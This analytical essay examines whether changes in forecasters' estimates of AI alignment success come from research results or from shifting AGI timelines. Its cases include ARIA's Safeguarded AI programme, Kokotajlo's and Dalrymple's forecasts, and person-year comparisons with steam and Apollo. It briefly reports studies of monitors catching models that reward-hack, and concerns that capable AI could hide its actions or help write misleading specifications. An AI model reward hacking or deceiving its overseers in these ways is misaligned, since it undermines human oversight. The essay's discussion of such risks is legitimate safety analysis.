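Dalrymple gave no probability that the programme would succeed, but he said how quickly the approach would have to work. He hoped that rival developers and governments would agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. He thought they might agree if they believed those defences would take less than 15 years and that they would get more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

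These thresholds come from a simple game between two players, who each choose the safe route or the mainstream one. Suppose the restrictions last *T* years, during which safe AI earns a fraction *α₀* of what unrestricted AI would earn. With a yearly discount factor *γ*, the players keep this fraction of the total value:

$$\alpha=\alpha_0(1-\gamma^T)+\gamma^T$$

Dalrymple set *γ* using an interest rate of 5.33%. He assumed that people currently expected the safe route to take 30 years and earn 3%. The players would then keep only 23% of the value and wouldn't want to cooperate. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, they would keep 54%, and each player would do best by cooperating, provided the other did too. Almost all of the 54% comes from the years after the restrictions end, so in this model shortening the route matters much more than earning a few more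 percentage points while the restrictions last.

The model also starts from a neutral 50% chance of an AI accident, which Dalrymple chose to represent minimal confidence, not to forecast the risk. This figure is unrelated to the programme's chance of success.

Dalrymple's plan was partly a way to postpone the deadline for alignment work, which most alignment agendas can't influence. Rivals who accepted the restrictions would hold back the most dangerous uses of AI while the work continued.

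### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning award

ARIA meant to give the £18 million to a single non-profit. It wanted strict security and governance because the same capabilities could help people misuse AI. The work had four objectives: helping experts write world models, reasoning consistently about those models, verifying that plans are safe, and training controllers that could pass verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the main phase, set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and scheduled the work for 2026 and 2027.

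Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had exceeded expectations too. He told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants, because he now expected many of the planned capabilities to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. This was close to the application deadline, so ARIA probably decided several weeks before the interview.

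Dalrymple's reason for the cancellation was that a dedicated team had become less valuable, and ARIA stopped before it had finished choosing one. The cancellation is therefore almost no evidence about whether a good team could have done the work. Without knowing this, an outsider could suspect that the applications were poor, because ARIA had warned applicants in April that it might fund nobody if no team convinced it.

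### When AI progress replaces part of the research

Dalrymple attributed the programme's change of route to the speed of AI progress and spoke of "shorter timelines to societal change from AI". This is partly a timeline update, because faster progress left the programme less time. But faster progress also made some of the planned research unnecessary, because companies were building general models that could probably do the same job.

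In the formula from the MIRI case, the pace a programme needs is *W*/*D*, the work left divided by the years until AGI. AI progress increased *W* for interpretability, but for Safeguarded AI it reduced both *W* and *D*. A programme with ten units of work and ten years left needs to complete one unit a year. If general models take over four of those units and AGI comes four years sooner, the required pace is still one unit a year.

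The same news can make one part of a programme less valuable and another more valuable. Suppose a working gatekeeper needs both good tools and capable AI, and the chances of getting them are independent. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ready in time | 40% | 30% |
| Tools ready in time, with £18 million more | 50% | 40% |
| AI capable enough, without a dedicated team | 10% | 70% |
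| AI capable enough, with a dedicated team | 50% | 75% |
| **Success if the £18 million pays for the team** | **20%** | **22.5%** |
| **Success if the £18 million pays for tools** | **5%** | **28%** |

Before the news, the team is clearly the better investment. Afterwards the team adds little, because the AI will probably be good enough anyway. Better tools become more valuable, because there will be capable AI to use them. The funder should therefore move the money to the tools, as ARIA did. In this example the overall chance of success rises, although the deadline is closer and the tools are less likely to be ready.

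The case for moving the money doesn't depend on an earlier date for transformative AI. Even if Dalrymple had still expected it in the same year, learning that ordinary models would soon write good proofs would have removed most of the dedicated team's value. So the conditional success estimates changed, which violates the rigidity condition for a pure timeline update. No research setback caused the change, and it may have been in the programme's favour.

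Test results from 2025 partly support Dalrymple's expectation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote programs that provably met 82% of the specifications in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. Proofs of this kind used to require a great deal of work. For example, engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system.

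But the models in this benchmark received the specification and only had to satisfy it. They didn't have to describe an electricity grid accurately or train a controller for one. The results are good evidence that general models can take over much of the proof work, and much weaker evidence about the other objectives of the cancelled area.

ARIA had asked applicants to predict how far their own work would improve performance over two years, allowing for general AI progress. Such predictions would directly estimate how much a dedicated team adds. ARIA published no success probability before or after the change, so nobody can say whether its confidence in the programme rose or fell.

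### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the applications area later. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine teams working on this area across the UK. One team, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, these first projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. ARIA dropped the planned second call, which would have funded working products for physical systems such as grids.

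ARIA chose cybersecurity instead and is giving eight projects £22 million, over twice what it had planned for the dropped call. It also renumbered its areas, so "Technical Area 2", which used to mean machine learning, now means applications. Someone who sees new funding for Technical Area 2 could easily think ARIA had revived the cancelled work. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page, still lists the old machine-learning call as cancelled.

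Dalrymple gave two reasons for preferring information technology. Researchers get feedback faster there, which matters more when time is short, and AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people. The second reason would hold even if transformative AI were decades away, because the attacks are already a problem.

ARIA gave a further reason on the programme page. It had hoped to show that companies could greatly reduce the risks of powerful AI by offering it through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get the same capabilities without it, so the plan assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available. ARIA considers that assumption false because of the pace of AI progress. This explanation is incomplete, since open availability also depends on companies' decisions about access.

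### Less hope of an international agreement

In spring 2026 Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal practice. ARIA usually appoints directors for three years, and Dalrymple had served almost three. The handover is therefore poor evidence that he or ARIA had lost faith in the idea.

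*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for the programme's new direction. One is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to tools. The other is that a timely international consensus on using gatekeepers "has become less likely".

This second reason is political. Even a perfect gatekeeper built on schedule would protect the world poorly if the leading developers deployed their most powerful systems without one. Less hope of agreement makes the original aim less likely to succeed, no matter when transformative AI arrives. It also removes some of the extra time that an agreement would have gained.

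Ammann responded by changing the programme's goal. Dalrymple had hoped to show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Ammann wants to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into, and defines success in the narrow sense as credible demonstrations before the programme ends. Her goal could get a higher success estimate than Dalrymple's even if the proofs had become no easier. The same problem arose when Neel Nanda gave up a small chance of a huge success in interpretability for a large chance of a moderate one.

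Six months before this thesis, ARIA claimed that the programme's vision was unchanged. That is true of the method. Ammann still wants AI to produce work with proofs that a simple program can check, and she kept the technical requirements for the modelling language almost word for word. The claim is much less true of the purpose, because the programme's central goal is no longer a world that deploys every powerful AI through gatekeepers.

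### What a proof leaves out

The most basic doubt about the original vision is that a proof covers only the model. If engineers leave a failure out of their description of the grid, or forget to forbid some kind of harm, the AI can satisfy every condition and still hurt people. Dalrymple's main replies were that human experts would audit the model and that software would watch for signs of reality departing from it. He also looked for applications that scientists can already understand, measure and predict well. That makes early success more likely, but success with power grids would be weak evidence that anyone can specify safety for an AI that gives political advice.

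Another doubt is whether anyone can find proofs for systems this complex. Dalrymple wrote that many people considered the standard impossible or impracticable, and he admitted that relying on AI to find proofs might not work. After public feedback on his first version, he broadened the machine-learning area to accept some methods that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. He presented this as a wider choice of approaches, but it is also a weaker guarantee, because no real computer reaches that limit.

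Ammann also accepts that a direct proof for a neural network running a power grid may be infeasible. She places more hope in certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind, a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system settles, the system is stable. Researchers can train a second neural network to supply the function, so the checker only has to confirm that the function has the required properties.

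Relying on general models adds a newer worry that an AI could help write a misleading specification. The checker catches false proofs but wouldn't detect this. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Part of her tools budget pays for ways to help people find hidden assumptions in the specifications they audit.

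Cybersecurity avoids some of these difficulties, since a program's behaviour is much easier to describe completely than a country's electricity supply. In an earlier project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified software also withstood serious attacks during tests in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs don't cover phishing or other ways of deceiving people, and ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

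ARIA also concedes that specifications can be incomplete and that real attackers may find routes nobody modelled. It therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack every system its researchers verify. The projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. Each eight-week cycle would begin with six weeks of building, so the first attack would come in mid-October.

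## Forecasters for whom the research looks better and the deadline worse

ARIA published no probability that its Safeguarded AI programme would succeed, but the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, has estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction. In January 2026 he lowered that estimate from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Two months earlier he had spoken of shorter timelines to societal change from AI. Shorter timelines normally make a catastrophe look more likely, so on their own they should have raised his estimate. He must have come to see AI as less dangerous at any given date, by enough to outweigh the effect of the shorter timelines.

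The new estimate assumes that nobody makes further progress on alignment. A forecaster who thinks the existing methods are nearly enough has little reason to worry about how many years researchers have left. Dalrymple found current models better aligned than he had expected, which made him more hopeful about using weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. His optimism about the research therefore depends partly on the pace of AI progress, because developers would get fewer tries if models began to improve in sudden jumps.

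Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees good news in the research but expects powerful AI very soon. He writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their training on human text, which makes it easier to give them written principles. But he expects problems to be most likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it then has many more ways to hide what it does. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

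Amodei's company has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction a probability of about 6%, under its own, more precise definition of the term. So someone could share his hopes for the research and still expect a much later deadline.

Other researchers doubt that the good results will extend to much more capable models. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that basic methods for supervising AI had worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break down once models are far more capable than people. If they are right, today's results should raise the estimated chance of aligning the next few models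 much more than the chance of aligning a superintelligence.

### A lower risk, and most of the work still to do

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, separates the two judgements unusually clearly. Its author has followed the field since 2009, and his estimate of the risk from AI has fallen by at least half. He attributes the fall mainly to the properties of language models and to progress in aligning them. His timelines and his view of how quickly society was taking the problem seriously also changed, but in no consistent direction.

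Part of the improvement was luck. Before ChatGPT, many researchers worried about how to write human values into a formula for training an AI. The author thinks that language models largely removed this problem because they learn a usable description of human values from text. In the pace formula from the MIRI case, that reduces *W*, the work left, although no alignment researcher did that work. The improvement also depends on future AI resembling a language model, or at least consulting one. He accepts that this is an assumption, and some of the improvement would disappear if developers switched to a very different design.

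He sees a mixture of luck and progress in the fact that current models write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, which makes cheating easier to catch. In one study, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of its attempts to win rewards by cheating, while one that could also read the model's written reasoning caught 95%. He counts interpretability among the advances that took hard work. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general, and by June several teams had explained why and shown how to reverse it.

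Despite this, he guesses that the field is only about 10% of the way to solving alignment, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI might soon help with. He wants the field to finish within about five years but thinks it very likely won't. A forecaster who heard only that his risk estimate had halved would not know this.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

The author supports his guess by comparing alignment with older problems on a scale that Chris Olah of Anthropic had posted. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP is an open question in the theory of computing about whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too. The comparison measures effort in person-years, the work of one full-time person for a year.

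| Problem | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P versus NP (unsolved) | 3,000–6,000 so far | Since 1971 |
| AI safety and alignment (unfinished) | 3,600–27,000 so far | Since 2001 |

Most of these figures are rough, unreliable estimates that he got from AI models. For alignment, the ranges from ChatGPT and Claude barely overlapped, and he couldn't find a clear reason. He kept the lowest and highest values and used a midpoint of about 10,000.

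He then asked how far along the older efforts were after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when engineers were nearly done. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when American teams had test-fired captured German V-2s and a crewed Moon landing still seemed decades away. Alignment looks to him less finished than steam safety was at that point but more finished than rocketry, so he expects it to need more total work than steam safety and less than rocketry.

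His figures are at least consistent. If 10,000 person-years are 10–20% of the job, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000, which is between the figures for the steam engine and Apollo. With the full range for the work done so far, the total could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000. But the result depends mostly on the 10–20%, which he himself calls a gut feeling, and the person-years can't confirm it.

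The comparison with steam is also uneven, because 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years counted for steam safety came from boiler inspectors, who mostly enforced rules that others had worked out. Without the inspectors, steam safety took only about 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. Alignment has probably already used that much research and is clearly unfinished, so leaving out the inspectors strengthens the claim that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe.

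Another correction, for scope, makes the claim about Apollo less certain. The steam figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers everything needed to build and fly rockets. If the author had counted only work on keeping astronauts alive, the Apollo total would be smaller, and alignment might no longer be so far below it.

P versus NP shows a more serious limit of counting person-years. Mathematicians have put fewer person-years into it than engineers put into steam safety, but nobody knows how to solve it because they lack an idea rather than enough people. Someone who thinks alignment is like this believes that most present work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that the missing insight lies in an abstract area where few people work. MIRI's leaders hold a similar view. The author disagrees because safety in fields such as aviation usually comes from many layers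 of precautions, but he admits he can't rule their view out. Counting person-years can't settle the disagreement, since both sides can accept the same count.

### From a share of the work to a date

The author's projection assumes that progress is proportional to the total work done. The number of alignment researchers has grown by roughly 20% a year. If growth has been steady, the total work done grows at the same rate, so after five years it is

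$$1.2^5\approx 2.5$$

times as large. The field would go from 10% done to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. He proposes raising growth to 50% a year. That would multiply the number of researchers by 7.6 in five years, but the total work done only by

$$1+\frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 1.5}\,(1.5^5-1)\approx 4$$

because the total also includes the slower years before. The field would then be 40% or 80% done.

The author doesn't calculate a completion time, but the same assumptions imply one. At 20% growth, the field needs about 9 more years if it is 20% done and about 13 if it is 10% done, so it would finish between roughly 2035 and 2039. At 50% growth, it would need about 6 to 7.5 years.

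These dates are less hopeless than his verdict suggests. He assumes the field has perhaps 5–20 years, and 9 to 13 years falls inside that range. He says the research will very likely be late because he wants it ready by the early end of the range. That is a sensible aim, since a late result could be worthless.

The straight-line assumption is optimistic. He warns, adapting an old joke, that the last fifth of a job usually takes as long as the first four-fifths. If so, the whole job takes 1.6 times as much work as planned, and the 13 years become about 15. He expects a long final stretch in which researchers reduce the small remaining chances of failure. AI could speed up this part, but he doesn't trust imperfectly aligned AI to finish the job without close supervision.

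### Kokotajlo's dates go later and then earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also thinks that people can probably solve alignment given enough time. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with him from July 2026, in which he doubted that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He found it plausible that a few years would be enough with a large number of trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. But all things considered, he expected that nobody would solve the problem in time.

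His timelines are especially useful for judging whether dates drive estimates of risk, because they have recently moved both earlier and later. The dates in this table up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies a shift of about a year and a half that the project reported later.

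| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo first moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument about how much AI would still have to improve after doing well on benchmarks. By November he thought events were going somewhat slower than in his group's *AI 2027* scenario. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029, from about 25% to about 15%.

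Several newspapers exaggerated Kokotajlo's change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a median in the new one. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median comes later than the most likely year, so part of the apparent delay came from the change of statistic. His median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave reasons that concerned only AI capabilities. New models had continued a fast trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Kokotajlo now thought this horizon doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude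 Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the length of task an automated coder must handle reliably, from three years of human work to one.

Some of these dates depend heavily on the forecasting model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the project's 33-parameter model because changing one parameter could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier.

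By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added a method that avoids much of this problem. It starts from the speed-up *u* that AI gives to programmers at AI companies and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, would have to reach 20, and that *u* − 1 doubled every five months. The time left is then

$$5\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

which gives about mid-2028, close to his answer from time horizons. The inputs are still uncertain, since they rest partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed-up. But two quite different measurements led to nearly the same date.

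### Why a change in both directions is a better test

When a forecaster's dates only get earlier, a rise in their estimate of risk is hard to attribute to one cause. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 at the end of 2022. Over such a period, research can also disappoint and governments can fail to act, and any of these could raise his estimate of risk. That estimate could therefore rise as his dates got earlier, even if neither affected the other.

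A reversal in the expected date of AGI helps to separate the causes. If a forecaster's risk estimate fell when the date moved later and rose again when it moved earlier, that would point to timelines, since a string of failed experiments doesn't become more encouraging because AGI is expected two years later. A risk estimate that rose throughout 2025 and 2026 would point to research or politics.

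A reversal is also less likely to be the slow correction of an old mistake. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. In symbols, if *P_t* is today's probability, then

$$E[P_{t+1}\mid \text{what is known at }t]=P_t$$

A forecaster who revises their estimates in the same direction for years may have reacted too little to earlier evidence. Their estimates of the date and the risk could then move together only because they are still correcting both.

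This test works best on revisions that contain no news about alignment. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. Those corrections were not evidence about whether alignment methods work, so he had little reason to change his conditional estimates. Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision suits the test less well, because an impressive new AI model might also have changed his view of how hard such models are to align.

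### Whether his stated risk followed

Kokotajlo gave a risk of about 70% in a newspaper interview in 2024, when his median for AGI was 2027. He gave 70% again in an interview released on 13 July 2026. Hamamoto, who analysed the 2026 interview for the company TIMEWELL, notes that the figure is for a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control, although many people assumed from the headline that it was for human extinction.

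The unchanged 70% is weak evidence that dates don't drive his estimate, because his median in mid-2026 was only about two years later than in 2024. He also seems to have published no comparable figure around January 2026, when his dates were at their latest, so it is unclear whether his risk estimate fell and rose again in between. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview from September 2025, presents alignment as unsolved and AGI as possible by 2029, but doesn't put a number on their combined effect.

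Even a figure from January might not have settled the matter, because the expected change is small. In 2022, Kokotajlo estimated the risk at 90% for arrival in 2025–2030, 75% for the 2030s and 50% for later dates. Suppose that in April 2025 he gave these periods probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10%. His longer timeline of January 2026 might have changed them to 40%, 45% and 15%, and his shorter one of April 2026 to 55%, 33% and 12%. These probabilities are invented but fit his medians. Combined with his 2022 estimates, they give an overall risk of 82%, then 77%, then 80%. Rounding to the nearest ten could hide most of that change.

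The test is even weaker for Lifland. In his 2022 estimates, the risk differs by only five points between the late 2020s and the 2030s, so moving a fifth of the probability from one period to the other would change his total risk estimate by one point.

Applying Kokotajlo's 2022 figures to the arrival dates he gave in mid-2026 implies a risk of around 80%, but he said 70%. If both numbers refer to roughly the same kind of catastrophe, the difference suggests he has become somewhat more optimistic about the outcome for a given arrival date.

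He had explained one such change in his risk estimate in 2023, when his median stayed at 2027. Prominent scientists had warned about AI, the public had taken those warnings better than he expected, and leading companies were calling for regulation. He also mentioned encouraging alignment research, though it was nowhere near solving the problem. AI capabilities were progressing about as he had predicted, so they gave him no reason to change his estimate.

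Politics may now affect his estimate more than dates do. His group's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that he put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead, and that his group gave the plan a 5–20% chance of happening. If the risk without the plan were 80%, the overall risk would be about 77% if the plan had a 5% chance and 67% if it had a 20% chance.

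That is twice the effect of the longer timelines in the calculation above. The plan would also require companies to publish their research methods and would spread AI more widely, so the effect isn't due only to the change in date. According to Lawfare, a site on law and security, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

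## How to tell the two apart, and where they cannot be separated

No person or organisation in these cases seems to have published a full set of conditional estimates both before and after a revision. Readers have to rely on the reasons people gave and the order of events to judge how much of a change came from research and how much from timelines.

| Case | What changed | Main reasons given | Due to research | Due to dates | Due to other causes | Confidence |
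|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme (2020) | Leaders gave it up as their main work | Too slow for the deadline and the difficulty | Most | Little, if any | None reported | Fairly high |
| MIRI on the whole field (2024) | Very little hope of success in time | Poor understanding, impressive models, a receptive public | Much, mostly before 2024 | Some | Kind of AGI expected, more hope in policy | Low |
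| MIRI's agent foundations team (2024) | MIRI parted with the team | AI advancing too fast | Some | Probably most | Belief that people should first enhance their intelligence | Moderate |
| Wentworth's plan (2021–2024) | From above 50% to below 50% | Lost hope that the field would help | Some | Possibly some | Missing colleagues | Moderate |
| Interpretability at Google DeepMind (2025) | Team gave up on full understanding | Weak results, need for feedback, AGI perhaps in 2–5 years | Most | Some | Team's skills suited neglected problems | Fairly high |
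| Safeguarded AI (2025–2026) | New route, then a new goal | General models would do planned work, agreement less likely | No setback reported | Some | Most | Fairly high |
| Dalrymple (2026) | Extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8% | Models better aligned than expected | Most | Pushed the other way | Unclear | Moderate |
| *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) | Risk at least halved | Nature of language models, alignment progress | Part | No consistent effect | Luck in how AI developed | Moderate |
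| Kokotajlo (2024–2026) | Risk stayed at about 70% | None given | Unclear | Small | Possibly politics | Low |

We can tell the two apart most confidently when someone explained a decision in detail or when the order of events rules out another reading. Confidence is low for MIRI's 2024 statement because MIRI presented its old pessimism, its reaction to new models and its hopes for policy together.

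### Five questions about a revised estimate

Someone who comes across a new revision can ask these questions, in this order:

1. Did success mean the same thing both times? If not, nobody can compare the two figures directly.
2. Did the estimate change for a fixed arrival date? If it didn't, for either the old expected date or the new one, the change is probably a timeline update.
3. Did estimates for unrelated agendas fall at the same time? If so, they may share a cause, such as an earlier deadline.
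4. Does the author cite a specific result? A failed test of the method suggests an agenda-specific update, while an impressive new AI model suggests a timeline update.
5. Would the author resume the work if given 20 more years? A "yes" suggests that the deadline was the problem, and a "no" suggests lost faith in the research.

Any of the answers can mislead, and readers often misjudge what the author counted as success. In the discussion of Soares's post *A note about differential technological development*, one reader thought that pessimism about alignment made more sense if the goal was utopia than if it was survival. Another commenter replied with a passage from Yudkowsky, who would accept a powerful AGI that did one decisive job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Readers who think he is demanding perfection will badly misread his low estimates.

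A new definition of success can also be evidence of a setback, because people lower their goals when they can't reach them. Neel Nanda's new aim for interpretability is partly an example of this. The best way to check is to ask the author for a new estimate under the old definition.

The question about a fixed date assumes that the author had a considered view for that date, which may not be true. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second implies a risk of about 8% if such AI existed, or 92% confidence in safety. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that in such a world, and he more than doubled his estimate. He thinks his first estimate may simply have been wrong, in which case neither research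 setbacks nor shorter timelines explain the change.

Comparing agendas works best when their chances of success depend to a similar degree on when AI arrives. Suppose two agendas each have a 10% chance of success if AI comes early and a 50% chance if it comes late. If the probability of early arrival rises from 40% to 70%, both success estimates fall from 34% to 22%. If one of them falls to 12% instead, the extra ten points need another explanation. The same change in timelines wouldn't lower the estimate for an agenda that is equally likely to succeed whether AI comes early or late.

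MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most other groups' proposals in 2020, so their estimates of those proposals' success had little room to fall. A better comparison is with MIRI's other theoretical work. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced the failure of the 2017 programme but also praised two new mathematical frameworks. Cartesian frames describe the different ways of drawing a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism is about reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner has considered. MIRI's interest in these frameworks fits the view that something had gone wrong with the programme itself.

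Estimates for several agendas can also fall together without a shorter timeline, because a major funder has withdrawn or because the agendas depend on the same assumption. For example, if researchers found that neural networks contain no clean concepts, that would hurt both Wentworth's plan and the ambitious form of interpretability, even though their methods are very different.

A specific result is most convincing when the author made a prediction beforehand, as Nanda's team did before testing sparse autoencoders. It also matters whether the opposite result would have raised the estimate. Carlsmith recalls someone in 2018 who would accept experimental evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. If people reason like this, experiments can lower their estimates but not raise them.

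The lack of a specific result doesn't rule out a research setback either, because theoretical work rarely fails in a clear-cut way. The delay in Wentworth's theory is visible only because he had published a schedule.

Asking about 20 more years can mislead in a different way. A researcher who says that time ran out doesn't have to admit that the idea was bad, and an outsider can't test a hypothetical answer. The order of events can expose an excuse. If the researcher stopped the work before her timelines shortened, shorter timelines can't be why she stopped. Another check is whether she returned to the work when forecasts moved later, as several did in 2025.

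A researcher may also answer "no" for reasons other than failed research, such as having found a better use for the 20 years or being tired of the subject. Soares and Yudkowsky would want people to spend extra time on enhancing human intelligence, and they would probably say so even if agent foundations had gone fairly well.

### One advance can change both parts

Even complete and honest answers may not separate the two causes, because a single advance in AI can bring the deadline closer and also change how hard alignment is, as language models did.

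In an example from Carlsmith, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If the model then turns out to be scary smart, their estimate rises to 50%. The model is evidence both that powerful AI is close and about how dangerous it will be. The formula from the worked calculation could still divide the eight-point rise if the person had two full tables of estimates. But the result wouldn't show what they would have thought after news that affected only the dates, because they never received such news.

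More capable AI can also make alignment research easier. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that people can mostly interpret what a large image-recognition network learns from photographs, but not what a smaller one learns from handwritten digits. If that is typical, researchers in some agendas can't learn much until AI improves, so the same advance that leaves them less time also gives them more useful systems to study.

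Alignment research can itself bring the deadline closer. Another commenter listed methods for supervising highly capable AI and noted that many of them, if they work, also make AI more useful. Good news about such a method both raises its conditional estimates of success and moves the expected arrival date earlier.

### The date affects the kind of AI

If transformative AI arrives by 2029, it will almost certainly resemble today's language models, because developers would have little time to replace them. AI that arrives in 2055 could have a very different design. The conditional estimates for 2029 and 2055 therefore differ in the kind of system they cover as well as in the amount of research done before it arrives.

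Let *k* stand for a kind of AI. The conditional estimate for period *i* is then itself an average:

$$s_i=\sum_k P(k\mid i)\,s_{ik}$$

Here *P(k | i)* is the probability that AI arriving in period *i* is of kind *k*, and *s_ik* is the agenda's chance of success with that kind of AI in that period.

A hypothetical agenda tries to catch misbehaviour by reading an AI's written reasoning. It has a 50% chance of success if the AI resembles a language model and a 10% chance otherwise, and extra years don't change either figure. If early AI has a 90% chance of resembling a language model and late AI has a 40% chance, the agenda's chance of success is 46% if AI arrives early and 26% if it arrives late. Raising the probability of early arrival from 40% to 70% therefore raises the overall estimate of success from 34% to 40%.

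Now suppose a company reveals a promising new design, and the chance that early AI will resemble a language model drops to 50%. This lowers the conditional estimate for early arrival from 46% to 30%. The dates haven't changed, and nobody has learned more about how well the method works on language models. But the formula for splitting a revision would count the whole fall as a change in conditional estimates, which a careless reader would mistake for a research setback.

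Asking how likely alignment is to succeed if AI still arrives in 2045 is ambiguous, because the answer depends on why AI takes that long. If governments halted development, researchers could spend the extra years studying today's models. If current methods stopped improving, the AI of 2045 would probably use a method that nobody has studied yet. The same researcher could reasonably give very different estimates for these two cases, so the question should specify the reason for the delay.

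### Why calendar years are a poor measure of research

Alignment research is growing quickly, so more work gets done in later years. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. That is about 29% growth a year. If growth continued at that rate, moving the deadline from 2035 to 2030 would halve the time available after 2025 but remove almost four-fifths of the work researchers would have done in that time.

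Some research takes a long time however many people join. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares illustrates this with an alignment problem that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of those into separate five-year projects, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years because each step depends on the one before.

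With *n* researchers, the whole job takes at least

$$\max\left(25,\ \frac{1000}{n}\right)\text{ years}$$

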